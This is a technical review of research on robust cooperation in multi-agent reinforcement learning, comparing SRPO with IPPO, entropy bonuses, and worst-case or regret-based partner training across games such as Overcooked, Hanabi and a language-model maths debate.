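Qu and colleagues compared SRPO with IPPO in three games (Overcooked, Tag and Hanabi) and in the language-model debate. For each game, they trained 10 or 30 pairs of agents per method, changing only the random seed, then tested the agents in every combination, including pairs of one IPPO and one SRPO agent. They show the scores in heat maps and charts, and describe the differences in the text without giving averages.

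| Game | Runs per method | Interactions per run | Private costs | SRPO's score with strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked | 30 | 2 million | Moves and collisions | Unchanged |
| Tag | 30 | 30 million | None | Almost unchanged |
| Hanabi | 10 | 30 million | None | Falls, but less than IPPO's |

The cross-play score is a fairer measure than the drop in the last column, which can mislead on its own. Two agents that act at random do equally well with any partner, so a small drop is good only if the scores are high. Comparing drops also favors SRPO. An IPPO agent trains only with its partner on the diagonal of the matrix. A two-player SRPO agent trains only with its adversary and first plays with the other agent from its own run during the test, so it has less to lose when that partner changes.

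### Two agents carrying onions

Qu and colleagues built a small version of Overcooked to test their theory. Two agents move around a 5×5 grid with a pot in the middle and onions in two fixed places. Picking up an onion earns each agent 1, and putting it in the pot earns each agent 10. Penalties apply individually, and an agent loses 0.2 for each move it makes and 2 for a collision. An agent can carry one onion at a time. After an onion is taken, a new one appears in its place with probability 0.2 at each step, so the average wait is five steps.

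IPPO training always ended in free-riding, with one agent avoiding movement while its partner carried the onions. The cross-play matrix had the familiar checkerboard pattern. With SRPO, both agents carried onions. They scored higher than IPPO agents when paired with their training partners, and they scored just as well with agents they had not trained with.

In the work game, ending free-riding lowered the score with the training partner because a second worker added nothing. Here a second carrier adds deliveries, so the pair can score higher. Even an onion in a corner takes only seven moves to fetch and deliver, so the agent bears a penalty of 1.4 for a reward of 11. An idle agent would therefore gain from any extra delivery it brought about. Idling makes sense only if the partner already collects most of the onions, or if the two would keep colliding (one collision carries the same penalty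 as ten moves).

Some IPPO runs may therefore have stopped learning at a poor solution without reaching an equilibrium. An evaluator could test this by freezing the busy agent and training the idle one further. If the idle agent starts to work, its idleness was a failure of learning and not a best reply. Qu and colleagues do not report such a test. They also infer free-riding from the checkerboard, although in this game they could measure its degree, δ, directly by comparing the two agents' penalties for moves and collisions.

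In a further experiment, Qu and colleagues kept ε at 0.1 and varied τ, and the results suggest that caution made the difference. At low values of τ, the agents still free-rode. As τ rose, the free-riding disappeared, separate runs settled on the same behaviour, and cross-play improved. This resembles the work game, where the free-riding equilibria vanish at a threshold. SRPO did better than IPPO over several orders of magnitude of τ, so its advantage is unlikely to be an accident of one setting.

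The paper reports the length of the tests inconsistently, as 10 episodes of 128 steps for each pair in a caption and 100 episodes of 100 steps in the appendix. The appendix also mentions a second, held-out kitchen that is missing from the description of the results. The number of episodes hardly affects the conclusion, because the average for each method covers 870 pairings of agents from different runs, which makes 8,700 episodes even at 10 per pairing.

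### Two chasers and a runner

Tag is a standard test environment in which two chasers pursue a runner around two obstacles for 100 steps. Both chasers score 1 whenever either touches the runner. Qu and colleagues first trained the runners, then froze one and trained chasers to catch it, so that only teammates were still learning.

IPPO chasers did slightly better than SRPO chasers with their training partner and runner. The IPPO chasers' score fell sharply with a new partner, and fell further when the runner was also new. SRPO chasers kept almost all of their score in both tests, and they also did better when paired with IPPO chasers. Qu and colleagues attribute SRPO's slightly lower score with its training partner and runner to the structure of the game, which does not meet the conditions of Theorem 4.1.

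They again interpret the checkerboard among IPPO agents as free-riding, but it cannot be free-riding by their own definition. The chasers incur no penalty for moving, so their private costs are equal and δ is zero whatever they do. A chaser hangs back because it also receives the reward when its partner makes the catch, which leaves the learning algorithm with little information about whether the chaser's own movements helped. This is the problem of *credit assignment*. Theorem 4.5 does not cover this problem, but training with an unhelpful adversary may still solve it, because an agent whose partner rarely catches anyone has to make catches itself to be rewarded.

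The result with the new runner is more surprising, because SRPO's adversary replaces only the other chaser, so the objective doesn't prepare agents for a runner that moves differently. Perhaps a chaser that can't count on its partner learns to follow the runner, while IPPO chasers learn a joint routine that works only on the runner they trained with. The test used only one new runner, so the result is promising but doesn't yet establish a benefit.

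### Hanabi without much caution

Qu and colleagues tested their reduced Hanabi with two and four players. In the four-player test, players 1 and 2 came from one training run and players 3 and 4 from another, so each player had one familiar teammate and two strangers. SRPO agents scored lower with strangers in both versions, but IPPO agents' scores dropped more.

The Hanabi result is weak evidence that strategic risk aversion helps, because τ was so low that the two methods should have been almost the same. The difference in their results probably had another cause.

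One possible cause is the adversary's imperfect copying of the teammate. Another is chance, since each method had only ten runs. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* reports that cross-play scores tend to cluster around several distinct values, so a small sample can easily miss some of the clusters. In one of its experiments, three runs out of eight were much weaker than the rest. If three runs out of ten were that weak, they would take part in 24 of the 45 possible pairings and lower the average. Because each run appears in nine pairings, the 45 pairings are not independent observations. Forkel and colleagues recommend estimating the error by using each run in only one pairing, which leaves five pairings from ten runs and fifteen from the thirty runs in Overcooked and Tag.

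### More entropy instead of more caution

Forkel and colleagues rely on a high entropy bonus instead of caution. After training, they *greedify* each policy, meaning that the agent always takes its most probable action. The table shows their results in full-size Hanabi, where the maximum score is 25. The high bonus is 0.05, or 0.08 for five players.

| Players | Low bonus (0.01), self-play | Low bonus, cross-play | High bonus, self-play | High bonus, cross-play |
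|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

Scores can be close to zero because a team that loses all its life tokens through wrong plays scores 0, however many cards it has played. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) explains the rules and adapts Hanabi and a miniature version of it for language models. Each row is based on only four or five runs, because a single run took between 40 and 100 hours, but the differences are very large.

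Qu and colleagues set the bonus in Hanabi at 0.001, a tenth of the low value in the table. Their networks also had no memory of earlier turns, and Forkel and colleagues found that such networks need a much higher bonus than networks with memory before separate runs become compatible. The two versions of Hanabi differ in size and the bonuses are not strictly comparable, but Qu and colleagues were still comparing SRPO with IPPO at a setting where IPPO could be expected to have poor cross-play. According to Forkel and colleagues, the study from which Qu and colleagues took their reduced Hanabi had already reported that a bonus of 0.05 gave better cross-play than 0.01 in the three-colour and four-colour games.

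A high entropy bonus can stand in for caution because the agent learns beside a partner that often makes mistakes, and greedifying then picks out the action that does best beside such a partner. An SRPO agent also trains with a partner that makes mistakes, but an adversary chooses harmful ones instead of leaving them to chance.

This difference can matter a lot in the work game. Even with no caution, entropy alone removes the free-riding equilibria once ε reaches about 0.25, only slightly above the 0.2 that Qu and colleagues used in their example. The next table gives the average payoff between strangers, before and after greedifying, for two costs of working.

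| Training | Cost 0.4 | Cost 0.4, greedified | Cost 0.6 | Cost 0.6, greedified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (ε = 0.2, τ = 0) | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| More entropy (ε = 0.25, τ = 0) | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Caution (ε = 0.2, τ = 10) | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.40 |

At a cost of 0.4, agents with more entropy work 55% of the time. Once greedified, they always work and do as well as greedified cautious agents. At a cost of 0.6, they work only 45% of the time, so greedifying makes them all idle and they get nothing. Cautious agents still work about three quarters of the time at this higher cost because they prepare for a partner who idles. Without greedifying, cautious agents do best in both games. With it, they tie with the higher-entropy agents in one game and do slightly worse than ordinarily trained agents in the other.

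Forkel and colleagues give their own example of an entropy bonus failing. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns them both 10, a wrong guess loses them 10, and declining to guess earns 1. Alice can send Bob one of two meaningless signals without penalty, show him the animal for a penalty, or end the game for a reward of 1. Pairs trained together invent a code, and strangers with opposite codes score −10. When the penalty for showing the animal is 3, a high entropy bonus leads every run to the best policy that strangers can share, in which Alice shows the animal, Bob names it, and they score 7.

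When showing the animal costs 8, the same policy would still score 2, but Alice learns to end the game for 1. If Bob always guesses, showing him the animal is worthwhile only if he names it correctly more than 95% of the time, compared with 70% at the lower cost. Bob is not that reliable with a high entropy bonus, and an adversary would make him less reliable still. As in the stag hunt, Alice's effort is useful only if Bob does his part. In such games, entropy and caution both push agents toward the safe option, even when cooperating would score more.

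The claims for entropy have become more modest since the work first appeared as *Entropy Is All You Need for Inter-Seed Cross-Play in Hanabi*. The current version has a narrower title, and an erratum withdraws part of the main theorem. The theorem now covers only learning that follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps, whereas real training takes larger steps and estimates the gradient from samples. Forkel and colleagues still expect the broader statement to be true but have not managed to repair the proof.

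In reply to the original version, Qu and colleagues varied ε in Overcooked and Tag and found that no amount of tuning made IPPO reliable with new partners. This supports caution, but two differences between their experiments and those of Forkel and colleagues leave room for doubt. First, Forkel and colleagues found that greedified agents in the standard Overcooked kitchens could keep improving in cross-play up to a bonus of 0.50, five times the main setting in Qu and colleagues' kitchen. Qu and colleagues do not describe greedifying their agents, and without that step a high bonus leaves agents acting partly at random. Second, the games differ, because players in the standard kitchens share every reward and have no private costs.

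The dispute is closest to settled in the onion game, where free-riding is the problem and strategic risk aversion had an effect that a range of entropy settings did not. In Hanabi the evidence favors entropy, whose published results are stronger than any Qu and colleagues claim for SRPO, though they did not vary ε there.

### How new the partners were

In all three games, every "new" partner had also been trained with IPPO or SRPO. Such partners would be poor stand-ins for independent ones if small programming choices changed how agents coordinate. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* tested this in the card game Yokai for other-play, the method that shuffles interchangeable features. The study trained 176 policies with 22 versions of the program, which differed in details such as network type, learning-rate schedule and starting weights. It discarded the 11 versions whose agents played badly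 even with their own partners.

Among the rest, agents from the same version averaged 4.89 together and agents from different versions averaged 4.85, a difference well within the margin of error, so programming details had no visible effect on other-play in this game. The same may not be true of SRPO, which has an extra network to train and an extra parameter to set.

Partners can also differ in much larger ways. A person, an old rule-based program or an agent trained by another method may behave in ways that neither IPPO nor SRPO ever produces. The mixed pairs in the matrix are a small step in this direction, and the result in Tag is encouraging. But the experiments include no people, and IPPO is the only competing method. The results do not show whether SRPO does better than other-play, training with a varied population, or training against the worst partner in a set. (One follow-up, *Strategically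 Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, also reports cross-play results, which bear mainly on the price of caution.)

### Two language models and one maths problem

The debate uses GSM8K, a collection of maths word problems for schoolchildren. Two language models first answer a problem separately. In each of two further rounds, each model receives both responses from the previous round and revises its answer. Qu and colleagues trained each of four small Qwen models, with 0.5, 0.6, 3 and 4 billion parameters, once with IPPO and once with SRPO.

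They then paired models of different sizes that had trained with the same method. The score was *joint accuracy*, the share of problems on which both models ended with the right answer.

| Pair (billions of parameters) | IPPO | SRPO | Gain in percentage points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 60.5% | 62.2% | 1.7 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 and 3 | 65.1% | 68.6% | 3.5 | 5.4% |
| 0.5 and 4 | 84.6% | 87.3% | 2.7 | 3.2% |
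| 0.6 and 3 | 57.3% | 61.6% | 4.3 | 7.5% |
| 0.6 and 4 | 71.1% | 84.8% | 13.7 | 19.3% |
| 3 and 4 | 70.9% | 73.2% | 2.3 | 3.2% |

In a second test, each trained model debated with a small Llama model from Meta, which had 1 billion parameters and no training in debate. Here only the trained model's answer counted.

| Trained model (billions of parameters) | IPPO | SRPO | Gain in percentage points | Relative gain |
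|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 40.5% | 2.7 | 7.1% |
| 0.6 | 58.7% | 67.1% | 8.4 | 14.3% |
| 3 | 55.2% | 63.2% | 8.0 | 14.5% |
| 4 | 90.1% | 91.7% | 1.6 | 1.8% |

SRPO is ahead in all ten comparisons, but the tables have no error bars, and Qu and colleagues do not report how many problems they used or how many times they trained each model. If they used the whole standard test set of 1,319 problems, the choice of problems alone would give each difference a standard error of one to two points. Three of the gains (13.7, 8.4 and 8.0) are far too large to explain this way, but most of the others are no more than about twice their standard error. Comparing the results problem by problem would be more precise, since both methods were tested on the same questions, but it would require the individual answers.

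Luck in training is harder to rule out. The ten comparisons involve only four models per method, so one unusually good or bad training run affects several comparisons. The 0.6-billion-parameter model accounts for two of the three large gains. Under IPPO, it reached 71.1% when paired with the largest model, while the smaller 0.5-billion model reached 84.6% with the same partner. SRPO raised the 0.6-billion model to 84.8%, about the same as the 0.5-billion model's score under IPPO. The largest gain may therefore reflect one poor IPPO run more than the effect of risk aversion.

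The 0.5-billion SRPO model gets 40.5% of the problems right when paired with Llama. When paired with the 4-billion model, it must get at least 87.3% right, because joint accuracy can't be higher than the accuracy of either model. Most of that improvement must come from adopting the stronger model's answers. A weak model does best in this debate by following its partner when the partner is right, which matters most in the first table, and resisting when the partner is wrong, which matters most in the second.

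SRPO improves both, as training against a misleading but plausible partner should. The appendix supports this explanation. The models' first answers, given before they see each other's work, were about equally accurate under both methods, so SRPO seems to have changed how they debate rather than how well they do maths. Final accuracy during training was slightly lower with SRPO, but those scores come from debates with the adversary. Counting how often models abandoned a right answer or corrected a wrong one would test the explanation directly.

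The relative gain is smallest for the 4-billion-parameter model paired with Llama. This is weak evidence that caution matters less for more capable models, because a model that is already right 90.1% of the time has little room to improve. SRPO removed about 16% of its errors, compared with 20% for the 0.6-billion model and 18% for the 3-billion model. All four models are far less capable than the frontier models of 2026, and a three-round discussion of a school problem is very different from the shared projects for which people now use teams of agents. Qu and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept.

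### Lazy partners in language-model teams

Qu and colleagues cite *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) as evidence that free-riding also occurs among large models. In that paper, Zhang, Li and colleagues (not the Zhang and Li behind the work on optimism) studied a type of team introduced in *ReMA* (2025). A planner breaks a maths problem into steps and checks progress, and a solver does the calculations. The two take turns, and both use the same underlying model with different instructions. The reward depends only on the final answer.

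After training, the solver often returned a blank, or copied or summarised what the planner had written. To measure each agent's influence, Zhang and colleagues prevented the model from attending to that agent's latest message and used the KL divergence to measure how much the model's predictions for the next message changed. A small change means that the message had little influence. Both roles had substantial influence before training, but the solver's fell well below the planner's afterwards.

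The effect on accuracy was less clear. On a set of 500 maths problems, the untrained team got 75.0% right and the trained team 74.4%. That is a difference of three problems, which could easily be chance, so the evidence of laziness is the drop in the solver's influence. An instruction to avoid trivial replies restored some of that influence and raised the trained team's score to 75.6%.

Zhang and colleagues trace the behaviour to how the training algorithm weights conversations. It divides each conversation's contribution to the updates by its number of turns, so that long conversations don't dominate. When a right answer takes two turns, each turn gets a weight of one half, but when it takes six, each gets a sixth. All else being equal, training reinforces the habits behind the shorter conversation three times as strongly. Conversations with a lazy solver tended to be shorter early in training,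 so lazy behaviour became more common.

The formula favours short conversations only when they end with a correct answer. By Zhang and colleagues' own theorem, its division gives each turn in a short conversation a larger weight whether the update is positive or negative, so short conversations that end with a wrong answer are penalised more, not less as they claim. Removing the division reduced laziness but did not eliminate it. Their full method, which also rewards messages that influence later steps and lets the solver discard its earlier work and start again, reached 78.4%.

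The reward doesn't penalize the solver's effort, so δ is zero here, as it is in Tag, and the solver's low effort has a different cause from free-riding, though it looks similar. Strategic risk aversion might still help, depending on which role trains against an adversary. If the planner sometimes made mistakes, the solver would have a reason to check the plan. But training the planner with a solver that sometimes made mistakes would teach it to do even more of the work itself, and in these teams it was already doing nearly all of it.

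## Training against the worst partner in a set

SRPO's adversary starts from one teammate and makes that teammate behave worse. Another way to make training pessimistic is to assemble a set of different partners and prepare the agent for whichever it handles worst.

Designers first used such sets to train for the average partner. In Fictitious Co-Play (Strouse et al., 2021), a designer trains several teams from different random seeds, then trains a new agent with partners from those teams. Maximum-entropy population training (Zhao et al., 2023) adds an entropy bonus that makes the partners more varied. Methods like these usually draw every partner equally often and maximise the agent's average score, so an agent can fail completely with a few partners and still do well overall.

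### Worst-case return, regret and CVaR

Suppose a kitchen robot may have to work with a partner that has stalled in a doorway, one with unusual habits, or one with familiar habits. The table shows how many dishes the pair delivers per shift under four policies. The first row gives the most that any robot could deliver with each partner, and bold marks the policy each criterion selects.

| Policy | Stalled partner | Unusual partner | Familiar partner | Average | Worst-case return | CVaR, worst two thirds | Worst-case regret |
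|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible reply | 2 | 8 | 12 | | | | |
| Specialist | 0 | 3 | 12 | **5.0** | 0 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Compromise | 0 | 5 | 9 | 4.7 | 0 | 2.5 | **3** |
| All-rounder | 1 | 6 | 6 | 4.3 | 1 | **3.5** | 6 |
| Soloist | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3.0 | **2** | 2.5 | 8 |

*Worst-case return* is an agent's lowest score with any partner in the set. *Regret* is how far the agent's score with a given partner falls below the score of the best possible reply to that partner, so the specialist's regret with the unusual partner is 8 − 3 = 5. *Worst-case regret* is the agent's largest regret with any partner in the set. CVaR, described earlier as an average over a partner's most harmful actions, here averages over the most difficult partners. With three equally likely partners, CVaR over the worst two thirds is the average of the two lowest scores.

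Every policy does worst with the stalled partner, so worst-case return depends only on that partner. This criterion selects the soloist, which delivers two more dishes than the specialist when paired with the stalled partner but eight fewer when paired with the familiar one. If the stalled partner blocked every delivery, all four policies would have a worst-case return of 0 and could not be ranked. The agent would also stop learning, because an adversary would always choose that partner and the agent would score 0 whatever it did. Regret avoids this problem because every policy has zero regret with a partner who makes success impossible, and the compromise remains the best choice.

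CVaR lies between the average and the worst case. When CVaR is taken over the worst two thirds, the adversary can raise a partner's probability from a third to at most a half, so a hopeless partner can take up at most half of the training.

Regret is harder to compute, because the designer has to estimate the best possible reply to each partner. Some regret is also unavoidable. *ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which two agents simultaneously fetch one of two objects each and succeed only if they choose different ones. If one partner always fetches the first object and another always fetches the second, no policy is best with both. Tossing a coin gives the lowest worst-case regret, though it fails half the time with either partner.

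In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 2 and 0, the training criterion affects whether the agent cooperates. Suppose the set contains one partner who always hunts stag and one who always hunts hare. An agent that maximises its worst-case return always hunts hare, the security strategy. An agent that hunts stag with probability x has a regret of 2 − 2x with the stag hunter and 2x with the hare hunter, so its worst-case regret is lowest when x is 0.5. Minimising worst-case regret therefore leads the agent to hunt hare half the time instead of always.

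### Choosing the worst from a fixed set

*A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) tests both worst-case criteria on fixed sets of partners. An adversary controls how often the agent meets each partner. As the agent improves with the current mix, the adversary shifts weight towards the partners with whom the agent has the lowest return or, in the other version, the highest regret. The mix also includes a copy of the agent itself.

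For a finite set, this contest has a solution at which the agent's expected return with any other mix of the same partners is at least as high as with the adversary's mix. The guarantee extends to new partners who behave much like someone in the set. If a new partner's action probabilities always differ from a training partner's by less than ε in total, the guaranteed return falls by at most εT²r/2, where T is the number of steps and r is the largest reward in one step. This bound is very loose. With 100 steps and rewards of at most 1, shifting one percentage point of probability from one action to another makes ε about 0.02, and the bound then allows a loss of 100, the highest possible total return.

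Villin and colleagues first tested agents on a three-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players get 4 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The training partners were nine simple strategies, including tit-for-tat and constant defection. The agent trained for worst-case return mostly defected, because its worst partner was the one that always defected. It scored at least 3 points in total with every partner, while the minimum for an agent trained on an equal mix of the partners was 2.

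Its worst-case regret, however, was 9, compared with 5.0 for the equal mix and 3.8 for the agent trained to minimise regret. Two copies that always cooperate get 12 points each and two that always defect get 3, a gap of exactly 9, so this regret probably comes from the games it played with itself. Preparing for the worst partner made it unable to cooperate even with a copy of itself. (With 512 slightly altered partners, it still had the highest average. In those games the score counts only the agent's own payoff, so exploiting a cooperative partner counts as success.)

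The second test used two kitchens from a version of Overcooked. Ten partners with varied attitudes to risk and to other players' rewards were used for training, and another ten for testing. Each delivered soup earned 20 points. The equal mix in the table is related to Fictitious Co-Play.

| Training criterion | Average, training partners | Worst, training partners | Average, new partners | Worst, new partners |
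|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case return | 266.9 | 225.3 | 195.7 | 66.0 |
| Worst-case regret | 232.0 | 144.3 | 172.2 | 65.1 |
| Equal mix | 209.7 | 96.8 | 151.4 | 33.6 |
| Self-play | 124.8 | 15.7 | 117.4 | 6.7 |

Both pessimistic methods roughly doubled the equal mix's worst score with new partners. They also beat it on the average over training partners, which is what training on an equal mix maximises, so the equal-mix agents must have stopped well short of their own optimum. Villin and colleagues suggest that the shifting mix works like a curriculum and speeds up learning. Some of the gain may therefore come from faster learning and would shrink with longer training. The results come from only three training runs per method.

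The worst score depends heavily on which partners are in the set. In the first row, it falls from 225 with training partners to 66 with new ones, although the designers generated both groups in the same way.

Worst-case return also did better here than the kitchen robot example suggests. Villin and colleagues assume that, with every partner, at least two policies score differently. This assumption rules out a partner who blocks everything, but it allows the stalled partner, with whom scores range from 0 to 2. Their partners had learned to cook, so perhaps none was bad enough to dominate training.

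### When the worst partner sabotages the task

A fixed set contains only the partners that someone thought to include. Training can instead generate new ones, but in a cooperative task, an adversary can easily minimise the agent's reward by making the task fail. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, call this *self-sabotage* because the adversary acts against its own interest in the original game.

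In their example, the agent has two actions and its partner has three. The partner's first two actions each suit a different one of the agent's actions, while the third gives both players −1 whatever the agent does. An unrestricted adversary always takes the third action, so the agent has nothing to learn. Lauffer and colleagues require the adversary to be *rational*, meaning its policy must be a best reply to at least one policy the agent could follow. This rules out the third action. The adversary then takes whichever of the other two the agent handles worse, and the agent learns to choose each of its actions half the time, which guarantees an average payoff of 0.5.

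Their algorithm, *rational policy gradient* (RPG), enforces this rule indirectly. The adversary trains only to score well with a third agent, called a manipulator, in a separate copy of the game. The manipulator acts so that what the adversary learns from it will lower the score of the agent under attack. This requires estimating how the manipulator's actions will change the adversary's next learning step, and such estimates are noisy and need large batches. In one application, adding manipulators made training about three times slower. Lauffer and colleagues also have no proof that the adversaries end up rational.

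RPG was tested in a game where two players collect red and green coins without seeing each other and score 1 when they present the same colour. Each row of the table is a way of training the agent, and the last three columns show the agent's score against different adversaries.

| Agent's training | Score in training | Unrestricted adversary | Rational, minimises return | Rational, maximises regret |
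|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Unrestricted adversary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rational adversary, return | 0.65 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Rational adversary, regret | 0.93 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The unrestricted adversary reduces every agent's score to zero by collecting no coins, so these scores can't distinguish the agents, and training against it fails completely. Against the regret-maximising adversary, both agents trained with rational adversaries do far better than the self-play agent. The self-play agent's score of 0.96 against the return-minimising adversary is not good evidence that it is robust, because the last column shows that it scores 0.16 with a partner that this adversary failed to find.

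Sabotage can also make a population look more varied than it is. *Adversarial diversity* trains several pairs of agents to score highly with their own partners and badly with agents from other pairs, in the hope that each pair will discover a different convention. In a small Overcooked kitchen, these agents scored 240 with their own partners and 1.25 with others. Videos showed them blocking the plate dispenser whenever they played with an agent from another pair. Agents trained with RPG scored 240 both with their own partners and with others.

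Lauffer and colleagues conclude that this kitchen has very little real diversity. But there, a rational adversary cut a self-play agent's score from 240 to 4.6 by walking counterclockwise where the agent expected clockwise movement, so the kitchen has at least two incompatible conventions, even if a well-trained agent can cope with both. The paper includes no agent trained on an equal mix of independently trained partners, so it does not show whether RPG improves on Fictitious Co-Play.

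### Difficult partners who can still cooperate

In each round, ROTATE trains a new teammate together with that teammate's ideal partner, rewards the teammate for increasing the current agent's regret, and adds the teammate to a growing pool. The agent then trains with every teammate in the pool equally often. Wang and colleagues chose not to draw the worst teammates more often, because training could then concentrate on conflicts that no policy can resolve, such as the one over the two objects.

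Regret does not prevent sabotage in partners that training generates. A teammate can work well with its ideal partner and wreck the task with anyone else, which makes the regret enormous. ROTATE therefore adds a bonus, with weight λ, for the teammate's score with its ideal partner. When this applies from the start of an episode, a teammate that maximises the objective must be able to reach a score of at least

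(λH + L)/(λ + 1)

with that partner. H is the highest score that any teammate could reach with its ideal partner, and L is the lowest score that any teammate could force on the current agent. If H is 10 and L is 0, a weight of 4 guarantees 8.

This bound covers only the start of an episode, so the teammate can still cooperate with its ideal partner and stop when it recognises a stranger. Wang and colleagues therefore also apply the regret and the bonus starting from situations midway through play, including those the teammate reaches with the current agent. To do well on this objective, the teammate has to remain useful to some partner in the situations the agent will face.

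An agent can be rational and still fail this requirement. A robot chef that cooks perfectly but shuts down permanently if anyone comes too close counts as rational, because it is a best reply to a partner who keeps its distance. But once it has shut down, no partner can achieve anything with it, so the ROTATE objective penalises it.

Wang and colleagues compared the objectives in a five-round game in which two players score 1 for matching choices, and either can end the game at a penalty of 1. Plain regret produced a teammate that was almost certain to end the game in over a third of the possible situations, while ROTATE's teammate almost never did so. When the bonus was applied only from the start, with a weight of 5, the average probability that the teammate would end the game was still 21%. In larger tasks, however, even this simpler bonus usually improved on plain regret.

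The main comparison covers a foraging game and five Overcooked kitchens. Wang and colleagues trained each method six times and tested the agents with 9 to 13 new teammates per task, some trained and some hand-written. Like ROTATE, *Minimax Return* works in rounds, but it generates teammates that minimise the agent's return. The average columns show the percentage of food eaten in the foraging game and the points scored in the kitchens. The worst-case columns show the score with the most difficult teammate as a share of the best possible score.

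| Task | ROTATE, average | Minimax Return, average | Fictitious Co-Play, average | ROTATE, worst case | Minimax Return, worst case | Fictitious Co-Play, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 89.5 | 19.0 | 77.9 | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| Cramped Room | 175.1 | 107.9 | 129.0 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 251.7 | 258.6 | 181.6 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Counter Circuit | 83.2 | 64.6 | 72.1 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
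| Coordination Ring | 115.5 | 77.9 | 78.3 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Forced Coordination | 107.0 | 36.3 | 83.1 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.37 |

Agents trained to maximize their worst return can still do very badly in the worst case. In foraging and Forced Coordination, Minimax Return's worst score is less than half that of Fictitious Co-Play, which trains for the average. Both tasks require the players to coordinate, so a hostile teammate can prevent the agent from learning anything. Minimax Return does best in Asymmetric Advantages, where each player has everything it needs to cook alone. This is consistent with the success of worst-case return in Villin and colleagues' experiments, because their adversary could only choose among partners who had learned to cook.

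ROTATE has a smaller lead over the strongest population method, CoMeDi, which builds a pool of partners with conflicting conventions and tries to discourage sabotage. CoMeDi averaged 85.8 in foraging, 111.6 in Coordination Ring and 103.5 in Forced Coordination, all within about 4% of ROTATE. With models that imitate recorded human players, CoMeDi was slightly ahead in two kitchens but did much worse than ROTATE in Asymmetric Advantages. ROTATE's main advantage is that it rarely fails badly with any one partner, but it has to train a teammate and an ideal partner from scratch in every round.

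### What the KL-anchored adversary gains and loses

SRPO needs no set of partners and no estimate of the best reply to each. Villin and colleagues used 10 million steps to estimate each best reply, a quarter of the number they used to train the agent itself. The KL penalty also discourages sabotage unless τ is high, so nobody has to define what counts as rational or competent.

The same penalty keeps the adversary away from unfamiliar conventions. Suppose a Hanabi player follows one hinting convention 99% of the time, and a stranger always follows the opposite one. Imitating the stranger for ten hints adds about 46 to the KL divergence. Even at τ = 10, the penalty is 4.6 points, about half the maximum score in the reduced Hanabi. Raising τ does not solve the problem, because the adversary can ruin the game with a few wrong plays, which carry a smaller penalty than ten consistent hints. It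 therefore has little reason to learn another convention that works.

If the set of training partners includes both conventions, an agent can learn to recognise which one its partner uses and adapt. In a version of the coin game where players could see each other, Lauffer and colleagues used RPG to train two pairs to prefer different colours. When agents from different pairs met, each began with its own colour, then they switched to a matching one and earned part of the reward.

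Cross-play between runs of one method can hide this weakness. In two Overcooked kitchens, Lauffer and colleagues found that self-play agents trained with a high entropy bonus worked well with one another but often scored close to zero with agents from other methods. In one kitchen, they were incompatible even with self-play agents trained with a lower bonus. SRPO agents that all learn the same behaviour could have the same problem. Qu and colleagues tested SRPO agents with IPPO agents, but not with agents trained to follow different conventions.

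None of these four papers directly compares SRPO with training against the worst partner in a set. The reduced Hanabi would suit such a comparison, because Qu and colleagues took it from Lauffer and colleagues. The closest available comparison is with Minimax Return, whose adversary has no KL penalty and so resembles SRPO's at a very high τ. Minimax Return fails in foraging and Forced Coordination, which suggests that SRPO would also fail there if τ were too high. These results don't show whether SRPO with a moderate τ would match ROTATE.

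## What caution costs in average reward

Whether caution lowers an agent's average reward depends on which average the designer means. *Reward with the training partner* is the agent's own payoff when it plays with the partner it trained with. *Average reward with new partners* depends on who those partners are and how often the agent meets each kind. *Joint welfare* is the sum of both players' payoffs, minus each player's private cost.

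Caution affects each of these differently in the work game, where one worker is enough and working reduces an agent's reward by 0.4. The table uses the equilibria described earlier for ε = 0.2. The strangers come from other runs of the same training method.

| Agent | Own reward, training partner | Own average, strangers | Joint welfare, training partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral worker | 0.55 | 0.59 | 1.38 |
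| Risk-neutral free-rider | 0.83 | 0.55 | 1.38 |
| Cautious agent (τ = 10) | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1.28 |

With the training partner, caution lowers the free-rider's average reward by 0.19 and raises the worker's by 0.09, so joint welfare falls by 0.10. A cautious agent does better than either the free-rider or the worker when paired with new partners.

### Why caution has a price against a fixed partner

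Suppose the partner's strategy, q, never changes. Ordinary training, if it succeeds, finds the strategy x₀ with the highest expected payoff U(x, q). A cautious strategy can match that payoff but not exceed it. The same reasoning applies to a single agent in a fixed environment, which is why Qu and colleagues say that robustness in that setting means sacrificing performance.

The risk-adjusted value V never exceeds the expected payoff U, and cautious training picks the strategy with the highest V, ignoring the entropy bonus. That strategy's expected payoff is therefore at least V(x₀, q), so caution lowers the expected payoff by at most U(x₀, q) − V(x₀, q). By Hoeffding's lemma, this difference is at most τR²/8, where R is the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs.

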